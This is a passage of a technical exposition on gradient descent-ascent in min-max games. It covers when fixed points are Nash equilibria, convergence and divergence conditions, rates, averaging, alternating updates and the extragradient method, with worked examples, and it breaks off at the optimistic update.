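The game x − y on the plane has no fixed point, even though the plane is convex and V is monotone, meaning that ⟨V(z) − V(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and z′. V is monotone in every convex-concave game. The game is therefore a counterexample to the claim by Wadia and colleagues that a convex allowed set and a monotone V guarantee a fixed point. The guarantee requires a further condition, such as a bounded set or strong convexity and concavity.

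If X and Y are compact and convex and the gradient of f is continuous, projected GDA is a continuous map from X × Y into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) use this argument in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* for functions that need not be convex-concave. If f is convex-concave, the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, so the argument gives a short proof that an equilibrium exists.

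If f is not convex-concave, Brouwer's theorem still guarantees a fixed point, but there may be no fixed point that is a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of (x − y)² on the unit square, which has no Nash equilibrium. If x and y differ, the x-player can do better by matching y, and if they are equal, the y-player can do better by moving away. Here V = (2(x − y), 2(x − y)), and the fixed points of projected GDA are exactly the points of the diagonal x = y, where y is the worst possible response to x.

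### Uniqueness

Suppose that (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria of the same minimax game. Changing one player's choice at a time gives

f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₂) ≤ f(x₁, y₂) ≤ f(x₁, y₁)

Each inequality holds because one of the two pairs is an equilibrium. The chain ends where it began, so all the values are equal, and (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are equilibria too. The players can therefore take their choices from different equilibria and still be at an equilibrium, which is not true of games in general. For convex-concave games, *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm* (2008) describes the set of equilibria as the product of the set of the x-player's best first moves and the set of the y-player's best first moves.

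A convex function is strictly convex if its graph touches each tangent at only one point, and a function is strictly concave if its negative is strictly convex. A strictly convex function has at most one minimizer. Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are Nash equilibria. If f is strictly convex in x for every y, then x₁ = x₂, because both minimize f(·, y₁). If f is also strictly concave in y for every x, then y₁ = y₂, so the game has at most one Nash equilibrium and simultaneous GDA has at most one fixed point.

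Strict convexity in x and strict concavity in y are both needed to guarantee that there is at most one equilibrium. The function f(x, y) = x² is strictly convex in x but constant in y, and every point (0, y) is an equilibrium. The two conditions together do not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The function f(x, y) = eˣ − eʸ satisfies both, but V = (eˣ, eʸ) is never zero, so there is no equilibrium.

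### A weaker condition than convexity

The unconstrained proof uses convexity only to show that a point with zero gradient is a global optimum. It therefore also works whenever, for every y, each stationary point of f(·, y) is a global minimum and, for every x, each stationary point of f(x, ·) is a global maximum.

Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, study one way to guarantee this, the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It requires positive constants μ₁ and μ₂ such that, at every (x, y),

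‖∇x f(x, y)‖² ≥ 2μ₁[f(x, y) − min_x′ f(x′, y)]

‖∇y f(x, y)‖² ≥ 2μ₂[max_y′ f(x, y′) − f(x, y)]

The brackets measure how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply. If both gradients are zero, both brackets must be zero, and neither player can gain anything. Yang and colleagues' example is

f(x, y) = x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y

which satisfies the condition with μ₁ = 1/16 and μ₂ = 1/11. Its curvature in x at (π/2, π/2) is −4, so it is not convex in x. Still, every fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one is the origin. To see that there is no other, note that any second equilibrium could exchange coordinates with the origin, but f(x, 0) = x² has only one minimum and f(0, y) = −4y² − 10 sin²y only one maximum.

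The PL condition doesn't include all convex-concave games. For example, f(x, y) = xy has no minimum over x when y = 1, so the first inequality is undefined. In *Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games*, Loizou, Berard and colleagues (2020) instead assume the conclusion, that f has at least one stationary point and all its stationary points are Nash equilibria. This assumption holds for xy and for some games that are not convex-concave, but it gives no test for whether a new function satisfies it.

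### Points that are nearly fixed

A program stops after finitely many steps, usually at a point where V is small but not zero. In a convex-concave game, the size of V limits how much the players could still gain.

Let z = (x, y) be the current point, and let x′ and y′ be any alternatives. By the tangent inequality in x, the x-player's gain from switching to x′ is at most

f(x, y) − f(x′, y) ≤ ∇x f(x, y)·(x − x′)

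By the tangent inequality in y, the y-player's gain from switching to y′ is at most

f(x, y′) − f(x, y) ≤ −∇y f(x, y)·(y − y′)

Adding the two lines cancels f(x, y). With z′ = (x′, y′), the sum is

f(x, y′) − f(x′, y) ≤ ⟨V(z), z − z′⟩

The left-hand side is the sum of the two players' gains, each measured with the opponent held fixed. The right-hand side is at most ‖V(z)‖ times the distance from z to z′. So if ‖V(z)‖ is at most ε and the alternatives lie within distance D, the gains add up to at most εD. Setting V(z) = 0 recovers the theorem, since neither player can then gain anything.

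At (0.1, 0.1) in the running example, V = (0.3, −0.1) has length about 0.32, so the total gain from alternatives within distance 1 is at most about 0.32. The largest total gain is actually 0.05. The x-player's best reply to y = 0.1 is −0.2, which lowers f from 0.02 to −0.025, a gain of 0.045. The y-player's best reply to x = 0.1 is 0.2, which raises f from 0.02 to 0.025, a gain of 0.005. For these two replies, ⟨V(z), z − z′⟩ is 0.1.

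The bound is loose partly because it uses tangents for a function that curves away from them. If f is μ-strongly convex in x and μ-strongly concave in y, adding the quadratic term (μ/2)‖x′ − x‖² and its counterpart for y shows that the total gain is at most ‖V(z)‖²/(2μ), however far away the alternatives are. In the example, μ = 1 and the bound is 0.1/2 = 0.05, which equals the true total gain. The same curvature limits the distance to the equilibrium to ‖V(z)‖/μ, which is 0.32 in the example, where the actual distance is 0.14.

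The duality gap is the largest total gain over all alternatives, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) likewise bounds the gap by the squared length of the gradient in a setting with a unique equilibrium. Without strong convexity and concavity, the gap can be infinite on unbounded sets, which makes it useless there. For f(x, y) = xy at the point (0.1, 0), V has length 0.1, but the gap is infinite because the y-player can gain any amount by making y large enough.

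Alacaoglu (2026), in *How to Make the Gradient Mapping Small for Constrained Stochastic Min-Max Problems*, discusses two alternatives. The restricted gap allows only deviations within a bounded set, but that set must contain both a solution and the algorithm's iterates, so choosing it generally requires knowing something about the solution. The gradient mapping measures how far one projected step moves, divided by the step size:

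(z − P(z − ηV(z)))/η

Here P projects each player's strategy onto that player's feasible set. The gradient mapping is zero exactly at the fixed points of projected GDA, and without constraints it equals V(z). With constraints, the length of V alone would be misleading because V can be nonzero at an equilibrium. For x − y on the unit square, V has length √2 at the equilibrium, where the gradient mapping is zero.

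### Two players with different losses

The proof looks at each player's problem separately, and it never uses the fact that one player's loss is the other's gain. So let the x-player minimize f(x, y) and the y-player minimize a second function g(x, y). The simultaneous update becomes

x_new = x − η∇x f(x, y)

y_new = y − η∇y g(x, y)

and V = (∇x f, ∇y g). Setting g = −f gives simultaneous GDA. If f and g are differentiable, f is convex in x for every y, g is convex in y for every x, and there are no constraints, then the fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

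For example, two firms produce x and y units of the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 − x − y. Their losses are their negative profits, f = −x(12 − x − y) and g = −y(12 − x − y), so V = (2x + y − 12, x + 2y − 12). The only fixed point is (4, 4), where each firm earns 16. At (3, 3) each would earn 18, but either firm could then earn more by producing more while the other stays at 3. At a fixed point, no player can improve alone, but a joint change may still help everyone unless the game is zero-sum.

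The variational inequality also applies to games with any number of players when each player has a separate closed convex set. *Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games* (2016) gives this version for continuously differentiable costs that are convex in each player's own action. *Extragradient with player sampling for faster Nash equilibrium finding* (2019) credits the connection to J. B. Rosen. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) proved that an equilibrium exists for concave games, in which each player maximizes a payoff that is concave in their own strategy. Minimizing a convex loss is equivalent to maximizing its negative, which is concave.

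Rosen also let each player's constraints depend on the others' strategies, and in that setting an equilibrium may not be a fixed point. Suppose that the players minimize ½x² and ½y² but must jointly keep x + y ≥ 1. Every point (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, since neither player can lower their own objective alone without breaking the constraint. If the update projects the pair onto the joint set, its only fixed point is (½, ½), which is one of these equilibria.

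The uniqueness result for minimax games doesn't carry over either. Let f = ½x² + xy and g = ½y² + xy. Each loss is strongly convex in its owner's variable, but V = (x + y, x + y), so every point on the line y = −x is an equilibrium. Rosen proved uniqueness under a stronger condition, now called diagonal strict concavity, which also restricts how each player's slope depends on the other's variable. For losses, it requires that, for some positive weights on the two halves of V, the weighted field W satisfies ⟨W(z) − W(z′), z − z′⟩ > 0 whenever z ≠ z′. A minimax game that is strictly convex in x and strictly concave in y satisfies this with equal weights.

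Vater and colleagues give a game that fails Rosen's condition but still has a single equilibrium. Its losses are f = x² + 3xy and g = y² + 3xy, so V = (2x + 3y, 3x + 2y) is zero only at the origin. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because f(x, 0) = x² and g(0, y) = y² are both minimized at zero. However, updates that start at any other point on the line y = −x move away from the origin for every positive step size.

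*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends this result to many-player games that need not be convex. The players act repeatedly in a changing environment, and each chooses a policy, a list of action probabilities for every state. Each player's utility is concave in how often the players visit each state and take each action there, but it need not be concave in the policies themselves. The paper proves that a player who cannot improve to first order cannot improve at all, provided that the game can start in any state with positive probability. The fixed points of the projected gradient update are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria, and Brouwer's theorem shows that at least one exists.

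## When the updates converge to the equilibrium and when they move away

If simultaneous GDA converges in an unconstrained convex-concave game with a continuous gradient, its limit is a Nash equilibrium, because the limit must be a fixed point and every fixed point in such a game is an equilibrium. But the updates may instead spiral away from the equilibrium or circle it forever. The outcome depends on the step size and on how the curvature of f compares with the interaction between the players.

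### The eigenvalue test

Suppose that the current point z is close to an equilibrium z*, where V is zero. One step gives

z_new − z* = (z − z*) − η(V(z) − V(z*)) ≈ (I − ηJ)(z − z*)

Here I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of V at z*. Each step therefore multiplies a small error by I − ηJ. The approximation is exact when f is quadratic, as in the running example, because V is then linear.

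Multiplying by the same matrix again and again shrinks every error to zero exactly when all the eigenvalues of that matrix have size below 1. An eigenvalue of J is a number λ such that Jv = λv for some nonzero vector v. It may be a complex number a + bi, whose size |λ| is √(a² + b²). Each eigenvalue λ of J gives an eigenvalue 1 − ηλ of I − ηJ, and

|1 − ηλ|² = (1 − ηa)² + η²b² = 1 − 2ηa + η²|λ|²

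A positive real part a pulls the updates towards the equilibrium, and a nonzero imaginary part b rotates them around it. For a positive step size η, the expression is below 1 exactly when η < 2a/|λ|². If every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, all small enough step sizes meet this condition for every eigenvalue. If any eigenvalue has a zero or negative real part, no positive step size does.

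A fixed point that passes the test is linearly stable, and the updates converge to it from every start that is close enough. Zhang and colleagues also bound the error after t steps by a constant times (ρ + ε)ᵗ for any ε > 0, where ρ is the spectral radius of I − ηJ (the size of its largest eigenvalue). *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) uses a looser definition of linear stability that also allows eigenvalues of size exactly 1. Such eigenvalues don't guarantee convergence. For example, if f is constant, every eigenvalue of the update is 1 and no point ever moves.

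In the running example, f(x, y) = ½x² + 2xy − ½y², J has rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i. The test therefore requires η < 2/5. With η = 0.1, |1 − ηλ|² is 0.85, so the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by 15 per cent at each step.

In a convex-concave game, no eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. For a real vector u = (u₁, u₂), the interaction terms in uᵀJu cancel because one off-diagonal block of J is the negative transpose of the other. So uᵀJu equals the curvature of f in x along u₁ minus its curvature in y along u₂, which is never negative because f is convex in x and concave in y. Zhang and colleagues prove that the real part of any eigenvalue is a weighted average of values of uᵀJu/‖u‖². The real part can still be zero, and then the test fails for every step size.

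### A game with no curvature

The game f(x, y) = xy is the simplest case in which the real part is zero. Its only equilibrium is the origin, J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the eigenvalues are i and −i. The update is

x_new = x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx

Squaring and adding the two lines gives

x_new² + y_new² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

So the squared distance to the equilibrium grows by exactly the factor 1 + η² at every step, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) also show in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. With η = 0.1 the factor is 1.01, and the distance itself is about 1.64 times its starting value after 100 steps and about 145 times after 1,000.

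At (x, y) the step is η(−y, x), which is at a right angle to the line from the origin to (x, y). If the current distance from the origin is r, the step has length ηr, so by Pythagoras' theorem the new distance is r√(1 + η²). From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the step leads to (1, 0.1), at a distance of 1.005. Each step turns the point by about 5.7 degrees, so a full lap takes about 63 steps and ends about 37 per cent farther from the origin. Beznosikov, Kormakov and colleagues (2026) use this right-angle picture in *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning* to explain why they avoid plain GDA.

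The gradient flow stays on its circle because it changes direction continuously. A step of positive length follows the tangent and ends outside the circle. A smaller η reduces this drift but doesn't remove it. A hundred steps with η = 0.1 and a thousand steps with η = 0.01 cover the same amount of time in the flow, and the second run increases the distance from the equilibrium by only 5 per cent.

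Shrinking the steps over time doesn't make the updates converge either. If step t has size 1/t, the squared distance from the origin grows by a total factor of about 3.68, the product of 1 + 1/t² over all t. The players stay within a bounded region, but every step takes them farther from the origin. Shugart and Altschuler extend the argument to step sizes that differ between the players and change from step to step. One update of xy with step sizes α and β multiplies (x, y) by a matrix with determinant 1 + αβ. The determinant measures how much the matrix expands areas, so if neither step size is ever negative, the updates never shrink the area of a region of starting points and can't carry the whole region to the origin. In *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026) also describe oscillation without convergence as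 the known behavior of GDA with non-negative step sizes, even in simple bilinear games.

Larger bilinear games f(x, y) = xᵀBy behave in the same way. Gidel and colleagues use the singular value decomposition of B to rotate each player's coordinates, which splits the game into separate copies of xy, each scaled by a singular value σ of B. Simultaneous GDA acts on each copy as it does on xy with step size ησ, so the squared distance from the equilibrium in that copy is multiplied by 1 + η²σ² at each step. Where σ is zero, the players don't interact and their coordinates stay fixed.

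The eigenvalues of the update in one copy are 1 + iησ and 1 − iησ, both with absolute value √(1 + η²σ²). Zhang and colleagues give the spectral radius as 1 + η²σ², where σ is the largest singular value, but that is the square of the spectral radius. Their divergence theorem is about squared distances, so 1 + η²σ² is the correct factor there.

### Why curvature brings the updates in

Now let f be μ-strongly convex in x and μ-strongly concave in y, and let V be M-Lipschitz, which means that

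‖V(z) − V(z′)‖ ≤ M‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′

V and ∇f differ only in the sign of the y-player's half, so M equals the smoothness constant L of f in both variables together.

With curvature, V always has a component that points away from the equilibrium, so −V has a component that points towards it. To prove this, take any z = (x, y) and z′ = (x′, y′). The bound on the players' total gain, with the quadratic terms from strong convexity and concavity included, is

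f(x, y′) − f(x′, y) ≤ ⟨V(z), z − z′⟩ − (μ/2)‖z − z′‖²

Exchanging z and z′ gives

f(x′, y) − f(x, y′) ≤ ⟨V(z′), z′ − z⟩ − (μ/2)‖z − z′‖²

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so

⟨V(z) − V(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z′‖²

A field with this property is μ-strongly monotone. Next, expand the squared distance to the equilibrium z* after one step:

‖z_new − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨V(z), z − z*⟩ + η²‖V(z)‖²

Because V(z*) = 0, strong monotonicity makes the inner product at least μ‖z − z*‖², and the Lipschitz condition makes ‖V(z)‖ at most M‖z − z*‖. Therefore

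‖z_new − z*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²M²)‖z − z*‖²

The factor is below 1 whenever 0 < η < 2μ/M². It is smallest at η = μ/M², where it equals 1 − μ²/M². Unlike the eigenvalue test, this proof applies to every starting point.

The same calculation with any two points in place of z and z* shows that one step brings them closer together by at least the same factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point, so the equilibrium exists. Projection onto a closed convex set never increases the distance between two points, so projected GDA converges at least as fast.

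In the running example, μ = 1 and M² = 5, and the inequalities hold with equality, so each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by exactly 1 − 2η + 5η². The best step size is η = 0.2, which makes this factor 0.8. At η = 0.4 the factor is 1 and the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Above 0.4 they diverge.

### The cost of interaction

In the game f(x, y) = ½x² + cxy − ½y², c changes the strength of the interaction but not the curvature in x or y. Here μ = 1 and M² = 1 + c². The table shows how the step sizes change with c, and how many steps the best step size takes to cut the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 1,000.

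| Interaction c | Best η | Diverges above η | Steps for a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 62 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.077 | 353 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 1,389 |

Zhang and colleagues use the game with c = 10 to illustrate slow convergence. Its step size limit is 2/101, and the updates need about 1,390 steps, compared with 62 in the running example. With η = 0.2, the best choice for c = 2, the distance to the equilibrium would more than double at every step.

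With condition number κ = L/μ, the best factor is 1 − 1/κ², so 2κ² ln(R) steps are enough to divide the distance by R. Zhang and colleagues state the same κ² dependence for starts near the equilibrium. For gradient descent on a single function, the number of steps needed is proportional to κ. When κ = √101, as in the game with c = 10, gradient descent is guaranteed to cut the distance a thousandfold in at most 35 steps.

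The difference comes from the direction of the gradient. For a convex L-smooth function g with a minimum at x*, the inner product ⟨∇g(x), x − x*⟩ is at least ‖∇g(x)‖²/L. A long gradient therefore always has a large component along the line to the minimum, and a step of size 1/L doesn't move x away from it. In a game, V can be long but almost perpendicular to the line to the equilibrium. When c = 10 and the players are at distance 1 from the equilibrium, a step moves them η towards it and 10η at a right angle, so the squared distance becomes (1 − η)² + 100η². For this distance to shrink, η has to be about a hundred times smaller than it could be without interaction, which also reduces the progress each step makes towards the equilibrium.

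The single number κ can exaggerate the problem, because it mixes the interaction with differences in curvature. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, separate the two. Their κx and κy compare the largest and smallest curvatures that the assumptions allow in x alone and in y alone. A third number, κxy, is the bound on the interaction divided by √(μxμy), where μx and μy are the two players' strong-convexity and strong-concavity constants. They prove that, up to a constant factor, simultaneous GDA needs

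(κx + κy + κxy²) log(1/ε)

steps to bring the squared distance down to ε, starting from a distance of about 1. Only the interaction is squared. If κx and κy are both 100 and κxy is 10, the sum is 300, while the older κ² count can be as large as 10,000.

Lee and colleagues prove a matching lower bound with a game in which each player has three variables. The method takes at least this many steps on that game, up to a constant factor, for every pair of constant positive step sizes, including unequal ones. So tuning the two step sizes can't remove the squared term in the worst case. *Convergence rate analysis of the gradient descent-ascent method* (2022) uses semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization over matrices, to find a rate for given constants. Its bound on a single step is exact for a large class of strongly convex-strongly concave games.

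### Curvature in only some places

Strong convexity and concavity are sufficient but not necessary for convergence. The function f(x, y) = xy − ½y² has no curvature in x. Its J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1), with eigenvalues ½ ± (√3/2)i, which have size 1. By the test, the updates therefore converge for every step size below 1. The xy term couples the players, so the y-player's curvature also damps the motion in x.

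The distance need not fall at every step, though. From (1, 0) with η = ½, the updates go to (1, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.75), (0.375, 0.75) and (0, 0.5625). The distance rises to 1.12 on the first step before falling, so the contraction proof cannot work here. Zhang and colleagues prove local convergence for a general version of this case, in which f is strongly concave in y and the interaction involves every direction of x. *Convergence rate analysis of the gradient descent-ascent method* also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for convergence at a geometric rate without strong convexity.

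Strict convexity and concavity, by contrast, are not enough for convergence with a fixed step size. Take f(x, y) = x⁴ + xy − y⁴, whose only equilibrium is the origin. The curvatures 12x² and −12y² vanish there, so J is the same as for xy and the updates leave the origin from almost every start nearby. Farther out, the quartic terms pull them back. One step changes the squared distance by

−8η(x⁴ + y⁴) + η²‖V‖²

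For small η, the players almost follow a circle of radius r, on which x⁴ + y⁴ averages ¾r⁴ and ‖V‖² averages about r². The two terms balance when r is about √(η/6). With η = 0.1, the updates settle into an orbit roughly 0.13 from the equilibrium, and quartering η halves that distance. Uzawa's theorem allows this behavior, since its step size depends on how close the players have to get to the equilibrium.

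### Averaging the points

Even when the updates spiral outwards, the average of the points that they visit can approach the equilibrium. For f(x, y) = xy, the updates themselves contain a formula for this average. Rewrite them as

x_{t+1} − x_t = −ηy_t

y_{t+1} − y_t = ηx_t

and add them up for t = 0 to T − 1. On the left, everything cancels except the first and last points. On the right, the sums are T times the averages x̄ and ȳ:

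x_T − x₀ = −ηTȳ

y_T − y₀ = ηTx̄

Squaring and adding gives

‖z̄‖ = ‖z_T − z₀‖/(ηT)

The distance from the average to the equilibrium is therefore the distance between the first and last points, divided by ηT. If the start is at distance 1, the last point is at distance (1 + η²)^(T/2), so

‖z̄‖ ≤ (1 + (1 + η²)^(T/2))/(ηT)

If η = 1/√T, then ηT = √T and (1 + 1/T)^(T/2) is below √e, or about 1.649, so the average is within 2.65/√T of the equilibrium. For T = 100 and η = 0.1, this bound is 0.265. When the updates start from (1, 0), the average is actually 0.255 from the equilibrium, while the last point is 1.64 away.

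The step size has to be chosen to suit the number of steps. If η stays at 0.1 for 1,000 steps, the last point is so far away that the average is at distance 1.44, farther out than the start. Gidel and colleagues prove that with any fixed η the average eventually diverges too, because the spiral grows exponentially while averaging divides only by T. The method is also slow, since getting the bound down to 0.01 takes about 70,000 steps, even with η chosen in advance for that number.

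Averaging works in other convex-concave games as long as V stays bounded. Suppose that ‖V‖ never exceeds G, and compare the updates with a fixed alternative u = (x′, y′) within distance D of the start. Each step satisfies

‖z_{t+1} − u‖² = ‖z_t − u‖² − 2η⟨V(z_t), z_t − u⟩ + η²‖V(z_t)‖²

The inner product is at least f(x_t, y′) − f(x′, y_t), by the tangent inequalities. Adding up T steps cancels the intermediate distances. Since f is convex in x and concave in y, the average of f(x_t, y′) − f(x′, y_t) over all the steps is at least f(x̄, y′) − f(x′, ȳ). The result is

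f(x̄, y′) − f(x′, ȳ) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

With η = D/(G√T), the right-hand side is DG/√T, so the total gain from switching to (x′, y′) at the average point is at most proportional to 1/√T. Gidel and colleagues credit this rate to a 2009 paper by Nedić and Ozdaglar. The bound also holds for projected GDA, so it covers xy when x and y must stay between −1 and 1. Shugart and Altschuler point out that x and y themselves still fail to converge in that game, and that only the constraints keep them bounded.

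The average isn't a fixed point of the updates, and if the players restarted from it, they would spiral outwards again. The argument also relies on f being convex-concave, which it isn't in GAN training. Shugart and Altschuler note that averaging many sets of network weights there can produce a nonsensical model. This is one reason researchers have looked for changes to the update, such as extragradient steps, that make the last point converge.

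### An equilibrium that repels the players

The interaction terms cancel in uᵀJu only because one player's loss is the other's gain. In games without this property, the updates can move away from an equilibrium even if each loss is strongly convex in its player's own variable. Let the x-player minimize ½x² + 2xy and the y-player minimize ½y² + 2xy. When y = 0, the x-player's loss is ½x², which is smallest at x = 0. Likewise, y = 0 minimizes the y-player's loss when x = 0. So (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one because V = (x + 2y, 2x + y) is zero nowhere else.

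Here J has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), with eigenvalues 3 and −1. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 3η in the direction (1, 1) and by 1 + η in the direction (1, −1). With η = 0.1, players starting at (1, −1) move to (1.1, −1.1), then to (1.21, −1.21), and so on. Each player has a loss of −1.5 at (1, −1), compared with 0 at the equilibrium, and both losses keep falling as the players move out. Neither player could have made this gain alone. The same thing happens in Vater and colleagues' game with a single equilibrium, where the eigenvalues are 5 and −1.

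*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) describes a family of such games. Both players minimize the same function, (a/2)x² + bxy + (c/2)y², and the origin is an equilibrium that repels the updates whenever a and c are positive but ac < b². With a = c = 1 and b = 2, J is the matrix above, so this game has the same updates as the earlier one. These updates are gradient descent on ½x² + 2xy + ½y², and they move away from the origin because it is not a minimum of that function.

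Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, for small enough step sizes, the set of starting points from which the players converge to an equilibrium of this kind has volume zero. In the example, this set is the line y = x. With η = 0.1, the players converge to the origin from (1, 1) but not from (1, 0.99). The second starting point has a small component along (1, −1) that grows by 10 per cent per step, and after 50 steps the players are at about (0.59, −0.59).

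Mazumdar and colleagues also sampled random linear quadratic games, in which players with quadratic costs control a shared linear system over time. In many of these games, gradient play almost surely avoids the global Nash equilibrium. By contrast, they prove that in minimax games an equilibrium attracts the gradient flow if f has strictly positive curvature in x and strictly negative curvature in y at that point.

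## Changes to the update that keep the same fixed points

In the game f(x, y) = xy, the only fixed point of simultaneous GDA is the equilibrium, and the updates move away from it at every positive step size. Other update rules can have the same fixed points, the points where V = 0, but behave very differently elsewhere. In an unconstrained convex-concave game, the fixed points of any such rule are exactly the Nash equilibria, because that part of the theorem depends only on V. The rules differ in whether and how fast the players reach an equilibrium.

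Each method below runs on the objective xy, starting from (1, 0) with step size 0.5. At this step size, simultaneous GDA multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1.25 each iteration.

### Taking turns

Alternating GDA updates x first, then updates y using the new x. If a full step leaves (x, y) unchanged, then x did not change, so ∇x f(x, y) = 0. The y update therefore used the original x, and since y did not change either, ∇y f(x, y) = 0. Conversely, if both gradients are zero, neither update changes anything. Alternating GDA therefore has the same fixed points as simultaneous GDA, for any f and any positive step size.

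On xy, the players go from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.875) and (0.31, 1.03). Substituting the rule shows that x² − ηxy + y² never changes. Here it stays at 1, so the players move around an ellipse, at a distance between 0.89 and 1.15 from the equilibrium, and never converge. Zhang and colleagues state that the updates stay bounded on a bilinear game for every η ≤ 2/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of B. This fails at η = 2/σ. On xy, where σ = 1, setting η = 2 takes the players from (1, 0) to (1, 2), (−3, −4) and (5, 6), and their distance from the equilibrium keeps growing.

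Because the points stay bounded, their average converges much faster than it does under simultaneous GDA. Summing the updates over T steps gives an average of (y_T − y₀)/(ηT) for x₁ to x_T and (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT) for y₀ to y_{T−1}. With η = 0.5, this pair of averages is within 4.4/T of the equilibrium, so 440 steps bring it within 0.01. For simultaneous GDA, the bound gave about 70,000 steps for the same accuracy, with a step size chosen in advance for that number of steps.

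*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average under alternating play converges at a 1/T rate in games where the players choose probabilities, provided that some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. Without such an equilibrium, the paper proves the rate only locally. Its computed worst-case bounds for 5 to 50 steps on general bounded convex sets suggest a rate of 1/T for alternating play but only 1/√T for simultaneous play.

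Alternation also helps the last iterate once f has some curvature. An example is f(x, y) = ½x² + cxy − ½y². The x-player's half-step moves every point parallel to the x-axis and multiplies areas by 1 − η, whatever the value of c. The y-player's half-step does the same parallel to the y-axis, so a full step multiplies areas by (1 − η)². A simultaneous step multiplies them by (1 − η)² + c²η². When the two eigenvalues of the alternating step are a complex pair, each has size 1 − η, the same as when c = 0. For c = 10, alternating GDA with η = 0.1 needs roughly 70 steps to cut the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 1,000. Simultaneous GDA needs 1,389 at its best step size.

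Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for strongly convex-strongly concave games. With η = 1/(2L), every eigenvalue of the alternating step at the equilibrium has size at most 1 − 1/(2κ), so the number of steps grows in proportion to κ instead of κ². (Their L bounds the curvatures and the interaction separately, which changes κ by at most a factor of two.) The proof linearizes the update, so it covers only starting points close enough to the equilibrium.

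Lee and colleagues removed that restriction, at some cost in speed. From any start, alternating GDA needs at most a constant times

(κx + κy + κxy(√κx + √κy)) log(1/ε)

steps. If all three condition numbers are 100, the bracket is 2,200, compared with 10,200 for simultaneous GDA. When all three equal κ, the bound grows as κ^1.5, which leaves a gap to the local result. The gap may come from the proof and not from the method. For games of the form f(x) + xᵀBy − g(y), Zhang and colleagues had a computer search for global guarantees at a range of condition numbers, and the resulting step counts grew in proportion to κ.

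These theorems don't cover GANs, where f is generally not convex-concave, so Zhang and colleagues tested alternation on GANs in experiments. They trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). For plain stochastic gradient steps, the best step size for a small convolutional GAN was 0.005 with alternation and 0.002 without. For a residual network with about 85 layers across both players, it was 0.01 with alternation and 0.005 without. These results fit the theory, in which alternation helps by allowing larger steps.

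In the small GAN, alternating updates reached a lower FID in fewer iterations than simultaneous updates, and their samples at iteration 30,000 were visibly better. With AMSGrad, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, both versions had a best step size of 0.0005 and ended at similar scores, but the alternating version needed far fewer iterations. Zhang and colleagues tuned the step sizes on a single random seed. The best step sizes differed somewhat on other seeds, although the best curves looked similar.

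### Looking ahead

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, takes a trial step and then moves from the original point using the gradients at the trial point:

z_trial = z − ηV(z)

z_new = z − ηV(z_trial)

A point is fixed when V(z_trial) = 0, which is not obviously the same as V(z) = 0. But if V(z_trial) = 0 and f is L-smooth, then

‖V(z)‖ = ‖V(z) − V(z_trial)‖ ≤ L‖z − z_trial‖ = ηL‖V(z)‖

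If η is below 1/L, the gradients at the trial point can be zero only when V(z) = 0, so there are no extra fixed points. At η = 1/L, there can be extra fixed points. For ½x² − ½y², where L = 1, a trial step of size 1 from any point lands on the origin. The gradients there are zero, so the players stay where they started, and every point of the plane is fixed.

For xy, the extragradient step is

x_new = (1 − η²)x − ηy

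y_new = ηx + (1 − η²)y

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.8125 for η = 0.5. The trial step still moves outwards, but the gradient at the trial point has turned, so following it from the original point leads inwards. From (1, 0), the trial point is (1, 0.5) and the new point is (0.75, 0.5). Each step requires two gradient evaluations per player instead of one.

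The optimistic update avoids the second evaluation by reusing the previous gradient:

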